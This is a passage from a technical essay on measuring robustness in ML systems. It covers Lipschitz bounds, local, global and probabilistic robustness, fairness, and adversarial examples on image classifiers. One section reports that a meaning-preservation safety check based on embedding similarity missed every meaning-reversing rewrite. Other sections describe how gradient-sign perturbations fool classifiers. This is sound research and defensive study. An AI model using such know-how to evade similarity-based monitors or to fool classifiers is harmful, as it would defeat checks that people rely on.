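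An analyst could instead count a change as small if it preserves the meaning, as a paraphrase does, but someone then has to judge whether the meaning is the same. Morris and colleagues examined two programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a text classifier changes its answer. One of them turned a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated whether the changes preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", and the two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70.

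Morris and colleagues then tightened one program's limits on meaning and grammar to match human judgement. The share of texts on which it succeeded fell from over 80% to under 20%. The classifiers were the same, but they looked far less sensitive under a stricter definition of a small change.

Embeddings can replace the human judges, but they often miss negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes this partly to defining similarity mainly by topic, which is the same for "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white". In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed only by the words "very well" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

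Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check meant to stop software from changing the meaning of an instruction when rewriting it. The check raised an alarm if the similarity between the original and the rewrite fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, because all scored at least 0.832. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608.

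According to Frias, this happens because reversing an instruction usually means changing a word or two, while rewording it faithfully replaces most of the words. A score that follows the wording therefore tends to rank the reversal as closer to the original. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase closer 79% to 90% of the time. The sets had only ten pairs of each kind per task, but the results suggest that some embeddings capture the difference in meaning and that a single fixed threshold fails to detect it.

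Treating text as points in space has a further problem, which Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) describe in *NLP Verification* as the embedding gap. An analyst may prove that a classifier gives the same answer everywhere within some distance of a sentence's embedding, but almost none of the points in that region correspond to actual sentences. A larger region contains more sentences, but the proof is then more likely to fail.

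The region may also contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues wanted a chatbot to recognise every way of asking whether it is human. A language model rephrased one such question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which has a different meaning. If its embedding lies inside the region, the guarantee means that the chatbot will misclassify it. Drawing each region around a sentence and a set of its paraphrases made the proofs succeed more often and cover more real sentences, though the guarantee is still limited by the quality of the paraphrases.

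### Comparing properties of the data

Campion and colleagues avoid comparing raw data altogether. Their abstract Lipschitz continuity first reduces each input to a property of interest, η(x), and each output to a property ρ(f(x)). It then requires, for every pair of inputs,

D(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(x′))) ≤ k · d(η(x), η(x′))

One example is a simple malware detector that counts how often the byte "a", which stands for a malicious pattern, occurs in a file. The property η ignores the order of the bytes, so the distance between the files "ab" and "ba" is zero even though they are two edits apart. The property ρ keeps only the range that contains the count, such as 0–9 or 10–19, and D compares the upper ends of these ranges.

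One edit changes the count by at most 1. But if the count goes from 9 to 10, the upper end of its range goes from 9 to 19, so k must be at least 10. Campion and colleagues prove that 10 is enough. The condition also requires the range to stay the same when the file is only reordered, because reordering counts as an input change of zero and k times zero is zero.

A poor choice of property makes the condition impossible to meet. If η kept only the length of a file, a file of ten "a"s and a file of ten "b"s would be at distance zero. Their "a" counts, 10 and 0, fall in different ranges, so no k would satisfy the condition.

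As Campion and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary Lipschitz continuity can express the same requirement if the distance is designed for it. Keeping the property separate from the distance lets an analyst change one without changing the other, and supports proofs that work through a program command by command. However, composing two such functions does not automatically produce another, because the property preserved in the first function's output may not match the one the second needs in its input.

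This works well when η is easy to compute, as it is for byte counts. For a photograph, the relevant property is usually its content, which is what the classifier under test is meant to identify.

### Distances between outputs

Measuring output change requires its own distance. The general definition that Seshia and colleagues use has separate conditions for how much the input may change and how much the output must change to count as a failure.

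If the output is a label, the simplest distance is 0 for the same label and 1 for a different one. Mistaking a cat for a lynx is then as bad as mistaking it for a lorry, unless the analyst weights each confusion by its severity. Most classifiers also compute a vector of scores, one for each label, and measuring the change in these scores can give a different result. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, each has moved by only 0.02, but the label changes. If "cat" falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the label stays the same although the score has moved by 0.39. A stable label is enough for a photo album that sorts pictures by label, but not for a doctor who reads the score as a degree of confidence.

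A numerical command has a natural unit, but equal differences may not matter equally. A change of five percentage points in braking is harmless on an empty road but may determine whether a car just behind a lorry hits it. Seshia and colleagues therefore judge a component by its effect on the whole system. In their example, an automatic brake relies on a camera and an image classifier to detect obstacles, and the car must stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle.

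One method analyses the car's whole system twice, first as if its image classifier were always right and then as if it were always wrong. The classifier's errors could cause a failure in situations that are safe in the first analysis but unsafe in the second. The method searches only those situations for pictures that the classifier gets wrong, then checks whether each error would bring the car too close to an object. Misclassifying a distant object, for example, changes the label but may not affect safety.

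Free-text outputs are hard to compare for the same reasons as text inputs. An exact comparison treats "Yes" and "Yes, it is" as different answers. A comparison of embeddings may be too lenient. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes a grader that accepts an answer if its embedding similarity to a reference answer reaches 0.8. In Frias's tests, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding. A more reliable method is to extract the part that matters, such as a dose or a yes-or-no decision, and compare only that.

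### Systems that answer at random

For a system that randomises its answers, as language models often do, the output to compare is the probability distribution over answers. A standard distance between two such distributions, P and Q, is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum is over all possible answers y. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of answers under P and Q.

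Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. After someone removes a comma from the question, the figures become 55% and 45%. The distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, so δ = 0.2 would allow this change and δ = 0.1 would not.

Comparing one answer from each version would be misleading, because most of the disagreement comes from the model's own randomness. Two independent answers, one to each version, differ with a probability of 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.55, or 48%. Two answers to the original question already differ 42% of the time, so the comma adds only 6 percentage points.

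For a system that always gives the same answer to the same input, the total variation distance between two outputs is 0 if they are identical and 1 otherwise, no matter how much they differ. If a controller always commands 30% braking for one reading and 31% for the next, the distance between the two outputs is 1. The earth mover's distance, another standard choice, would be 1 percentage point, because it measures how far one must shift the probability to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation distance is also hard to estimate from samples of long written answers. A model rarely uses exactly the same words twice, so two batches of answers from the same distribution may have none in common, which gives an estimate of 1 even though the true distance is 0. Grouping the answers by meaning first reduces this problem, if the grouping is reliable.

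### When a small change should alter the answer

A bound on sensitivity can also be too strict. Adding "not" to an instruction or changing a dose from 10 mg to 90 mg alters at most four characters, but a system that responded the same way before and after either edit would be dangerous.

A single limit ε on the size of input changes can be too large for some changes and too small for others, a fault that Tramèr and colleagues studied in classifiers of handwritten digits. Suppose the smallest change that turns a certain 3 into a 5 has size 0.4, and a harmless change in lighting has size 0.6. If a classifier must keep its label under every change up to ε = 0.6, it has to call the 5 a 3. If ε is 0.3, the requirement allows the classifier to change its label when the lighting changes.

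Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing a distance that solves this problem is as hard as the original task of classifying the digits. Such a distance would have to put every picture closer to all pictures of the same digit than to any picture of a different digit. Anyone who had it could classify every picture correctly by keeping one labelled example of each digit and giving each new picture the label of the nearest example.

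They also showed that the problem occurs in practice. One classifier had a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that it would label 87% of the test pictures correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn them into other digits. For 88% of these pictures, at least 70% of the people who viewed them agreed on a new digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the 50, and on 63% of 100 pictures altered by a program.

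The proof behind the certificate was correct, but it relied on the false assumption that a change of up to 0.4 never alters the right answer.

Classifiers trained to resist small changes generally did worse than an ordinary classifier on such pictures. Where people saw a new digit after changes of up to 0.4, the ordinary classifier agreed with them 51% of the time and the five robust ones between 8% and 27%. The robust classifiers could still score well on the standard test because its digits are so tidy that crude clues are enough to identify them. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this collection, but not in general. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but classifiers trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

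Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found a partial remedy. They trained a digit classifier simultaneously on pictures altered in ways that should not affect the label and on 500 pictures in which the digit itself might have changed. Ten people labeled those 500 because the labels from the program that generated the pictures were unreliable.

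| Training | Correct after harmless changes | Correct on hand-altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80% |
| Against harmless changes only | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Against both at once | 79% | 71% |

Training on the two kinds of picture one after the other worked less well. The combined method gives up some performance on each fault to avoid a severe weakness in either, and it depends on people to say which changes matter. The tests used only 100 pictures of each kind, all showing simple digits.

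The fault also affects measurements on colour photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, searched for changes within the usual 8/255 limit that would fool their best CIFAR-10 classifier, which got 2,629 of the 10,000 altered pictures wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then looked at these 2,629 pictures, and the team judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the object named by the original label. The original label was therefore no longer a fair answer to expect in over a quarter of the apparent failures.

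This estimate is rough because it relies on three human judges. It applies to changes found by a deliberate search, which are far more likely to alter what a picture shows than random noise of the same size. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend that the test exclude pictures whose content has changed, which raises their classifier's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

For text, a tester can write some pairs with different wording and the same meaning, and others with nearly the same wording and opposite meanings. Frias looked for pairs of the second kind in the test suites of four software components that compare texts by embedding, and found none.

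## Must the bound hold at one input, at all inputs, or usually?

The braking controllers had to satisfy the (ε, δ) condition for every pair of nearby readings. People who check trained networks often require less, such as that the condition hold only around chosen inputs, or only with high probability. These requirements differ in their quantifiers, the "for all" or "with probability at least" in the formulas below.

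Local robustness at an input x₀:

for all x: if d(x₀, x) ≤ ε, then D(f(x₀), f(x)) ≤ δ

Global robustness:

for all x and x′: if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ

Probabilistic robustness, when someone draws x and x′ at random and accepts a failure rate of p:

Pr( D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ, given that d(x, x′) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − p

Braking controller B's command jumps at 20 m. With ε = 0.5 m and δ = 5 points, B is locally robust at 10 m but not at 19.9 m, so it is not globally robust. However, if readings are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 m, only 1 in 399 random pairs of readings within 0.5 m of each other has one reading on each side of the jump. B is therefore probabilistically robust with p = 0.01.

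Global robustness means local robustness at every input. It also implies probabilistic robustness for every p and every way of drawing the inputs. B is locally robust at 10 m and probabilistically robust, but not globally robust, so neither property implies global robustness. Local robustness at one input does not imply probabilistic robustness either, because the bound may fail everywhere else.

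Most research concerns local robustness, although it covers so little of the input space. *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, by Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, gives two reasons for this: global bounds are hard to prove, and few trained networks would satisfy a strict one. A program that checks local robustness can compute f(x₀) in advance and compare it with one other run of the network at a time, but a global check must compare two unknown runs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, by Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), reports that local tools can handle networks with thousands of neurons, while the best earlier global tool could handle only 15. The paper's own global tool can handle 500.

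A local guarantee for 1,000 test photographs covers a photograph that a user takes later only if it lies within ε of a tested one. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, suggest covering more of the input space by grouping similar inputs that share a label and checking a larger region around the centre of each group.

### Labels, scores and slopes

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare several versions of local robustness for classifiers. One requires every input within ε of x₀ to get the correct label. Another requires the scores for these inputs to stay within δ of the scores at x₀. The Lipschitz version requires the scores for these inputs to differ from those at x₀ by at most L times the input's distance from x₀.

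Suppose a network gives the probability that a handwritten digit is a 7 rather than a 9. The table applies the three requirements with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.2 and L = 2. The probabilities in all but the last row come from Casadio and colleagues, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Size of input change | Probability of "7" | Label | Score | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85% → 83% | pass | pass | pass |
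| 0.1 | 85% → 45% | fail | fail | fail |
| 0.1 | 51% → 91% | pass | fail | fail |
| 0.05 | 51% → 49% | fail | pass | pass |
| 0.01 | 85% → 70% | pass | pass | fail |

As with the braking controllers, a system that meets the Lipschitz requirement also meets the score requirement, here with δ = εL. The reverse is not true, as the last row shows. The label requirement neither implies the other two nor follows from them.

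Casadio and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks they trained to recognise clothes. They checked 200 test pictures with a verifier, a program that tries to prove such requirements. An ordinary network met the label requirement at 1.5% of the pictures and the score requirement at 0.5%. Training for the score requirement raised the score figure to 65.8% but the label figure only to 2%. Training for the Lipschitz requirement raised the score figure to 100% and the label figure to 34%, but none of the networks met the Lipschitz requirement itself at any picture.

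They advise against the label requirement where inputs may lie close to a decision boundary, since a small change to an ambiguous digit may rightly change its label. They consider the Lipschitz requirement the most desirable but the hardest to interpret. It is not obvious, for example, what it means for scores to change by at most twice the distance between two pictures.

### Why labels cannot be stable everywhere

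Almost no useful classifier can have globally robust labels. For example, a classifier might accept numbers from 0 to 1 and answer "low" below 0.5 and "high" from 0.5 up. For any positive ε up to 1, the inputs 0.5 − ε/4 and 0.5 + ε/4 are ε/2 apart but get different labels. If ε is 0.01, these inputs are 0.4975 and 0.5025.

Any classifier that gives different labels to two numbers a and b must also give different labels to some pair of inputs less than ε apart. If we divide the interval between a and b into equal steps shorter than ε, the label must change across at least one step, because the labels at a and b differ. The two ends of that step are such a pair.

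The argument works on any connected input space, meaning one that does not split into separate pieces. In such a space, steps shorter than ε can lead from any input to any other. If some inputs could not be reached from a given input this way, they would form a separate piece, at least ε from the inputs that could. So any classifier that uses more than one label gives different labels to some pair of inputs closer than ε, however small ε is.

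The argument still applies to digital pictures for most purposes, although they do not form a connected space because their colour values are whole numbers. A picture of a cat can become a picture of a dog of the same size in at most 255 steps, with each colour value changing by at most 1 per step. If a classifier labels both pictures correctly, its label must change at one of these steps, even though no one could see the difference.

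Most pictures along the way look like neither animal, so one response is to ignore them. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) requires stability only on "meaningful inputs", described by a program that generates them at random. If the meaningful cats and dogs are more than ε apart, a classifier can be robust on all of them. This approach gives no guarantee for other inputs, and someone has to specify which inputs are meaningful. It also fails if meaningful inputs shade into one another, as a badly written 7 shades into a 9.

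### Three ways around the boundary

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an "undecided" output, written ⊥. Any two inputs within ε of each other must get the same label unless at least one gets ⊥. With ε = 0.1, the classifier on the interval could output "low" below 0.45, "high" above 0.55 and ⊥ in between. Every "low" input is then more than 0.1 from every "high" one.

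Leino and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to decide when a neural network should answer. Suppose label j has the highest score, and the scores for labels i and j have Lipschitz constants Kᵢ and Kⱼ. If the input moves by at most r, the score for j can fall by at most Kⱼr and the score for i can rise by at most Kᵢr. The network therefore answers j only if its score exceeds the score of every other label i by more than (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r, so that no input change of at most r can alter which label scores highest. If every constant is 2 and r = 0.05, the lead must be more than 0.2.

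If two inputs pass this check with different labels, they must be more than 2r apart. Otherwise the point halfway between them would be within r of both and would need both labels. Setting r = ε/2 therefore gives global robustness for ε.

With this method, the classifier doesn't answer near the boundary, and one that always outputs ⊥ passes trivially. The output also still jumps between nearby inputs. In the example, 0.449 gets "low" and 0.451 gets ⊥, and if ⊥ counted as an ordinary third label, the boundary argument would apply again. The method helps only if it is acceptable to switch from either answer to whatever happens after ⊥. Photo software can leave a picture unsorted, but a car's controller must always output some braking command.

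Another solution is to bound the scores instead of the labels. The classifier on the interval could give "high" a probability of x and "low" a probability of 1 − x, both of which change no faster than the input. This guarantees nothing about the label, which still jumps if a later program picks the more probable one.

A third approach requires stable labels only where the classifier is confident, that is, where its highest class probability exceeds a threshold τ. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) requires x and x′ to have the same label whenever they are within ε of each other and the confidence at x exceeds τ. The 2026 paper weakens this condition, requiring the labels to agree only if the confidence exceeds τ at both inputs.

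On the interval, with probabilities x and 1 − x and τ = 0.75, the classifier is confident below 0.25 and above 0.75. If ε is 0.3, it fails the asymmetric condition, because 0.76 gets a confident "high" while 0.47, which is within ε, gets an uncertain "low". It passes the symmetric condition because confident inputs with different labels are more than 0.5 apart, which is farther than ε. Athavale and colleagues argue that the symmetric condition is enough when a person reviews uncertain cases. If a small change turns a 95% "dog" into a 60% "cat", and the system rejects predictions below 80%, nobody acts on the wrong label.

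Neither condition guarantees anything about inputs where the network has low confidence, and both depend on the scale of the network's raw scores. Dividing all of those scores by 10 lowers the network's confidence without changing any labels. A network may therefore pass because its confidence is never high enough for the condition to apply.

In the 2024 experiments, a small network that classified loan applicants as good or bad credit risks failed the asymmetric condition at confidence thresholds below 0.7, but Athavale and colleagues proved that it passed above 0.75. Networks for three other data sets passed at every threshold above 0.5, but a network can do this by giving everyone the same label. With two labels, confidence is 0.5 at the boundary between them, so a network that has a boundary can pass just above 0.5 only if its scores change very slowly near it.

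### Buridan's Principle

A mathematical function can jump from one value to another, but a physical device may be unable to. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no device can always make a discrete decision within a bounded time if its input varies continuously. The name comes from a story about a donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

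The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and A(x) is the donkey's position t seconds after it starts from x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If A is continuous, it must take every value in between. So for any t, however large, there are starting positions from which the donkey is still between the bales after t seconds.

The boundary argument shows that a device that always decides in time must have a jump. Lamport adds that physical devices respond continuously to their starting conditions, so they must sometimes fail to decide in time. Lamport and Palais prove this in *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (2017) for devices whose inputs and outputs are signals over time. A continuous device turns a connected set of inputs into a connected set of outputs. The outputs that show a completed decision by a fixed time fall into separate pieces, so the device must also have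 outputs that show no completed decision by then.

Adding an "undecided" option does not avoid the problem. In Lamport's example, a driver at a railway crossing plans to stop whenever he cannot tell whether he has time to cross, but he must still decide whether he can tell. Random noise does not help either, because it may push the device into indecision as easily as out of it.

Computer engineers met this problem in circuits that check whether another device has sent a signal. If 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes", a circuit that reads the wire while its voltage is changing may output 2.5 volts, which some later circuits treat as "no" and others as "yes". Engineers solve this by giving the circuit more time to settle. With a good design, the probability that it still hasn't settled falls exponentially with the waiting time, so a short delay makes this failure less likely than other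 faults.

An image classifier normally receives digital numbers, so it can answer in a fixed time, and its output jumps at the decision boundary rather than being delayed there. The light that reaches the camera is continuous, and the discrete choice starts with the circuit that turns that light into numbers. Lamport mentions video input as a case where the problem can arise.

The principle assumes that physical processes are continuous. No experiment can establish this, or show that a decision would take forever. Lamport concludes that, in practice, a decision may occasionally take much longer than expected. He leaves open whether this has ever caused a real accident.

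### Random pairs of inputs

The engineers' solution makes failure improbable rather than impossible, and probabilistic robustness relaxes the bound in the same way. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a version for systems that nobody is trying to fool. They argue that local robustness can be too strict, because it counts failures at inputs that would almost never occur, and also too weak, because it ignores inputs that nobody chose to check. Their condition is

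Pr( D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K · d(x, x′), given that d(x, x′) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − p

The inputs x and x′ come independently from the distribution of inputs that the system will receive, so the condition requires the Lipschitz bound to hold for most nearby pairs and gives more weight to common inputs than to rare ones. If p is zero and the restriction to nearby pairs is dropped, the condition becomes the ordinary Lipschitz condition, except on a set of pairs with total probability zero.

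Independent pairs suit some inputs better than others. About 1% of random pairs of distances between 0 and 100 m lie within half a metre of each other, but two unrelated photographs are almost never within 8/255 of each other in every colour value. For inputs like photographs, an analyst can instead choose one input and add random noise to it. *PROVEN* (2018) uses this approach. When it required a guarantee with 99.99% probability instead of certainty, it could certify up to 78.9% more noise as harmless for small networks and up to 32.8% more for large ones.

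A probabilistic guarantee may no longer hold when the distribution of inputs changes. Controller B fails for 1 in 399 nearby pairs when readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100 m. In traffic where the gap is always between 19 and 21 m, it fails for 1 in 7. Mangal, Nori and Orso suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, but the resulting guarantee may be of little use for the inputs the system actually receives. The later paper by Mangal and colleagues uses a second neural network to generate realistic inputs. If that network never generates inputs with fog, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

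Testing can also miss failures that are common enough to matter. A tester who tries 100 random nearby pairs on B has a 78% chance of missing the jump. But if the controller takes ten readings a second, and successive readings behave like random nearby pairs, it fails about once every 40 seconds. The probability p also doesn't limit the size of a failure, so a 60-point jump counts the same as a 6-point one.

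Random testing can be even more misleading when inputs have many dimensions. When Casadio and colleagues tried random changes on their networks, the score requirement held every time and a stricter form of the label requirement held over 98% of the time. They called these results "deceivingly high". For similar networks with ordinary training, the verifier had confirmed the label and score requirements for every small change at no more than 1.5% of pictures. Better estimates need sampling methods that concentrate on changes likely to violate the requirements.

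### Similar treatment for similar people

The question of whether a bound must hold for everyone also arises in decisions about people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define individual fairness as treating similar people similarly. Their classifier M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, such as an 80% chance of a loan and a 20% chance of a refusal. It is fair if, for every two people x and y,

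D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

This is a global Lipschitz condition with constant 1. D can be, for example, the total variation distance. The distance d measures how different two people are for the decision at hand.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 650, and d is the difference between two applicants' scores divided by 100. Applicants with scores of 649 and 650 are at distance 0.01, but one is certain to get a loan and the other is certain not to, so D is 1 and the rule is unfair. A lottery in which the chance of approval rises steadily from 0% at 600 to 100% at 700 would satisfy the condition. It avoids the jump at the cutoff because probabilities can vary continuously, but two applicants with identical scores may get different results.

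Refusing everyone also satisfies the condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the fair classifier that costs the lender least. They regard choosing d as one of the hardest parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation might propose d, and that it should be open to public debate. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that removing sensitive attributes from the data is not a substitute, because a postcode may reveal a person's ethnicity.

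The same condition covers differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. Here the inputs are databases, and the distance between two databases is proportional to the number of records in which they differ. Databases that differ in one record must give similar distributions of answers.

Athavale and colleagues tested a stricter form of fairness in their 2024 paper. If two people differ in a sensitive attribute but are otherwise nearly the same, the network must give them the same label whenever it is confident about one of them. They trained a network on data from COMPAS, a commercial program that judges and parole officers use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, the verifier still found unequal treatment at a confidence threshold of 99%, and could prove fairness only above 99.9%. With gender, it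 found unequal treatment at every threshold tested.

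## How sensitive are trained image classifiers and controllers?

An ordinary image classifier's scores vary continuously with the picture's pixels, but its label changes abruptly at a decision boundary. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such a boundary very close to every picture they tried, though one might expect boundaries to run only through pictures that are hard to name. They called the networks' behaviour "fairly discontinuous", although the layers they analysed were all continuous.

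For a picture x and a wrong label l, they searched for the shortest change r, in the Euclidean norm, that made the network answer l. Finding the very shortest one is hard, so an optimisation program minimised

c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the network is confident in l, and c sets how much the length of the change counts. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples.

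One of the networks was AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Over 64 photographs, the changes that made it misclassify them averaged 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps between the lowest and highest values. Two small networks misclassified about 1.6% of ordinary handwritten test digits, but misclassified every digit in the training set after changes averaging about 0.06.

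Changes made to fool one network also fooled another that was trained separately. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit collection, found changes that fooled one of them, and enlarged these changes to an average size of 0.1. The other network then misread 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% when random noise of the same size was added.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

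A typical layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants, and the max replaces negative numbers with zero. If the layer's input changes by r, then Wx + b changes by Wr, whose length is at most ‖W‖ · ‖r‖. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most ‖W‖, and for a chain of L layers

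K ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖

So a network made of such layers always has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound on it can be very large. Ten layers of norm 3 give a bound of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If the right label's score leads by 10, this bound guarantees the label only against changes shorter than about 0.00012. Changing a single colour value by one step is a change of length 0.0039, so the guarantee covers no change that a digital picture can undergo.

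The network may be much less sensitive than this. Its sensitivity reaches 59,049 only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 3 and the second by 1/3, and the next layer does the reverse. The bound is 3 × 3 = 9, but the two layers return any pair of positive numbers unchanged, and their true constant is 1.

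Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds between 2.75 and 11 for AlexNet's eight layers. These multiply to about 793,000, even without the network's normalisation steps. They concluded that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that any exist. Because small bounds rule them out, some training methods limit the layer norms. Ordinary training does not, and Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, derives from a mathematical model of training that the bound can keep growing even as training converges.

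Even the exact Lipschitz constant can greatly overstate the largest output change within ε, because the steepest slope may last only a tiny distance. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) examined how steeply a network's output changes right at individual photographs. The steepest slope was about a thousand times the constant that the researchers had estimated empirically, but such slopes lasted only for a very small distance around each photograph.

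### How tiny changes add up

An early guess was that deep networks are fooled because they are wildly non-linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued almost the opposite. Take a linear score, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Raise every input that has a positive weight by ε, and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. Every term then pushes the score up, and the total rise is

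ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight. In a 224 × 224 colour picture, with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 4/255, each of the 150,528 inputs adds less than 0.0002 to the score, but together they shift it by about 23.6. The maximum norm of the change is 4/255 no matter how many inputs there are, while its effect on the score grows with their number.

Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them largely from linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried a method that would work perfectly on a linear model. They calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's error, then moved every pixel by ε in that direction. With ε = 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an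 average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The original digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after a change of this size.

The linear account also helps explain why different networks misclassify the same altered images, since networks trained on the same task may learn similar weights. When the deep network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the linear account does not explain all the shared mistakes.

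The sum also doesn't explain why training produces weights large enough to cause trouble. A classifier that went by average brightness would be linear too, with a weight of 1/n on each of its n inputs, but raising every input by 4/255 would raise its score by only 4/255, however large the picture. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a rival explanation that addresses this. Pictures may contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can erase or reverse. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict the label, including these.

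A network whose units replace negative numbers with zero is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many such regions between a picture and its altered version, and more in the direction of the shortcut than in random directions. This refutes the strict form of Goodfellow's assumption that both pictures lie in the same region. The slopes in neighbouring regions may still be similar enough for small effects to add up, so the arithmetic remains a useful guide to how such large shifts are possible.

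### How the best image classifiers do now

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for classifiers designed to resist small changes. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of programs that search for a harmful change to each picture within a fixed limit. The table's CIFAR-10 results come from a copy of RobustBench stored in April 2026. The results for two harder collections, CIFAR-100 (100 categories of small pictures) and ImageNet (larger photographs), come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which took them from the same leaderboard. The limits are in the maximum norm.

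| Pictures and limit | Classifier | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | best listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | best listed | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | best listed | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ordinary classifier is slightly more accurate than the best robust one on unchanged pictures, but the search can alter any picture so that the ordinary classifier mislabels it.

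Accuracy after the search is lowered both by pictures that the classifier got wrong from the start and by those that the search made it get wrong. The share of correct labels that the search can overturn is a clearer measure of sensitivity. For the best listed classifiers, this share is about 21% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 40% on CIFAR-100. Bartoldson and colleagues, who developed the CIFAR-10 classifier, found that some of the pictures altered to fool it no longer clearly show the original object.

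However, a search can miss harmful changes. One CIFAR-10 classifier, which uses a method called MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place, but a search adapted to its design lowered its score to 73.10%. The best listed classifiers for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet also use MeanSparse, so their scores may be somewhat too high as well.

The leaderboard may not show the limit of what is possible either, because its newest model dates from 2024, according to Bunzel. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion pictures. Researchers still use the older models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested a set of them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A typical model classified 79.1% of the unchanged pictures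 correctly, and 53.1% after changes of up to 4/255.

### Noise and everyday changes

Random noise is far less harmful than a change of the same size chosen to cause an error. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the networks still labeled about half of them correctly. That noise was around 16 times as large as the chosen changes that made the networks fail on every digit.

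The linear score from before shows why. Suppose each of the 150,528 inputs moves up or down by 4/255 at random, instead of in the direction that its weight favours. Most of the effects now cancel. If all the weights have the same size m, the shift that remains is typically about

ε · m · √n

which is 0.06 here, or 388 times smaller than 23.6. If the right label leads by 1, this noise would have to produce a shift about 16 times its typical size to overturn it, which will practically never happen. Yet someone who knows the weights can overturn the label by moving just over 25,500 of the values, about a sixth of them, by a single step each.

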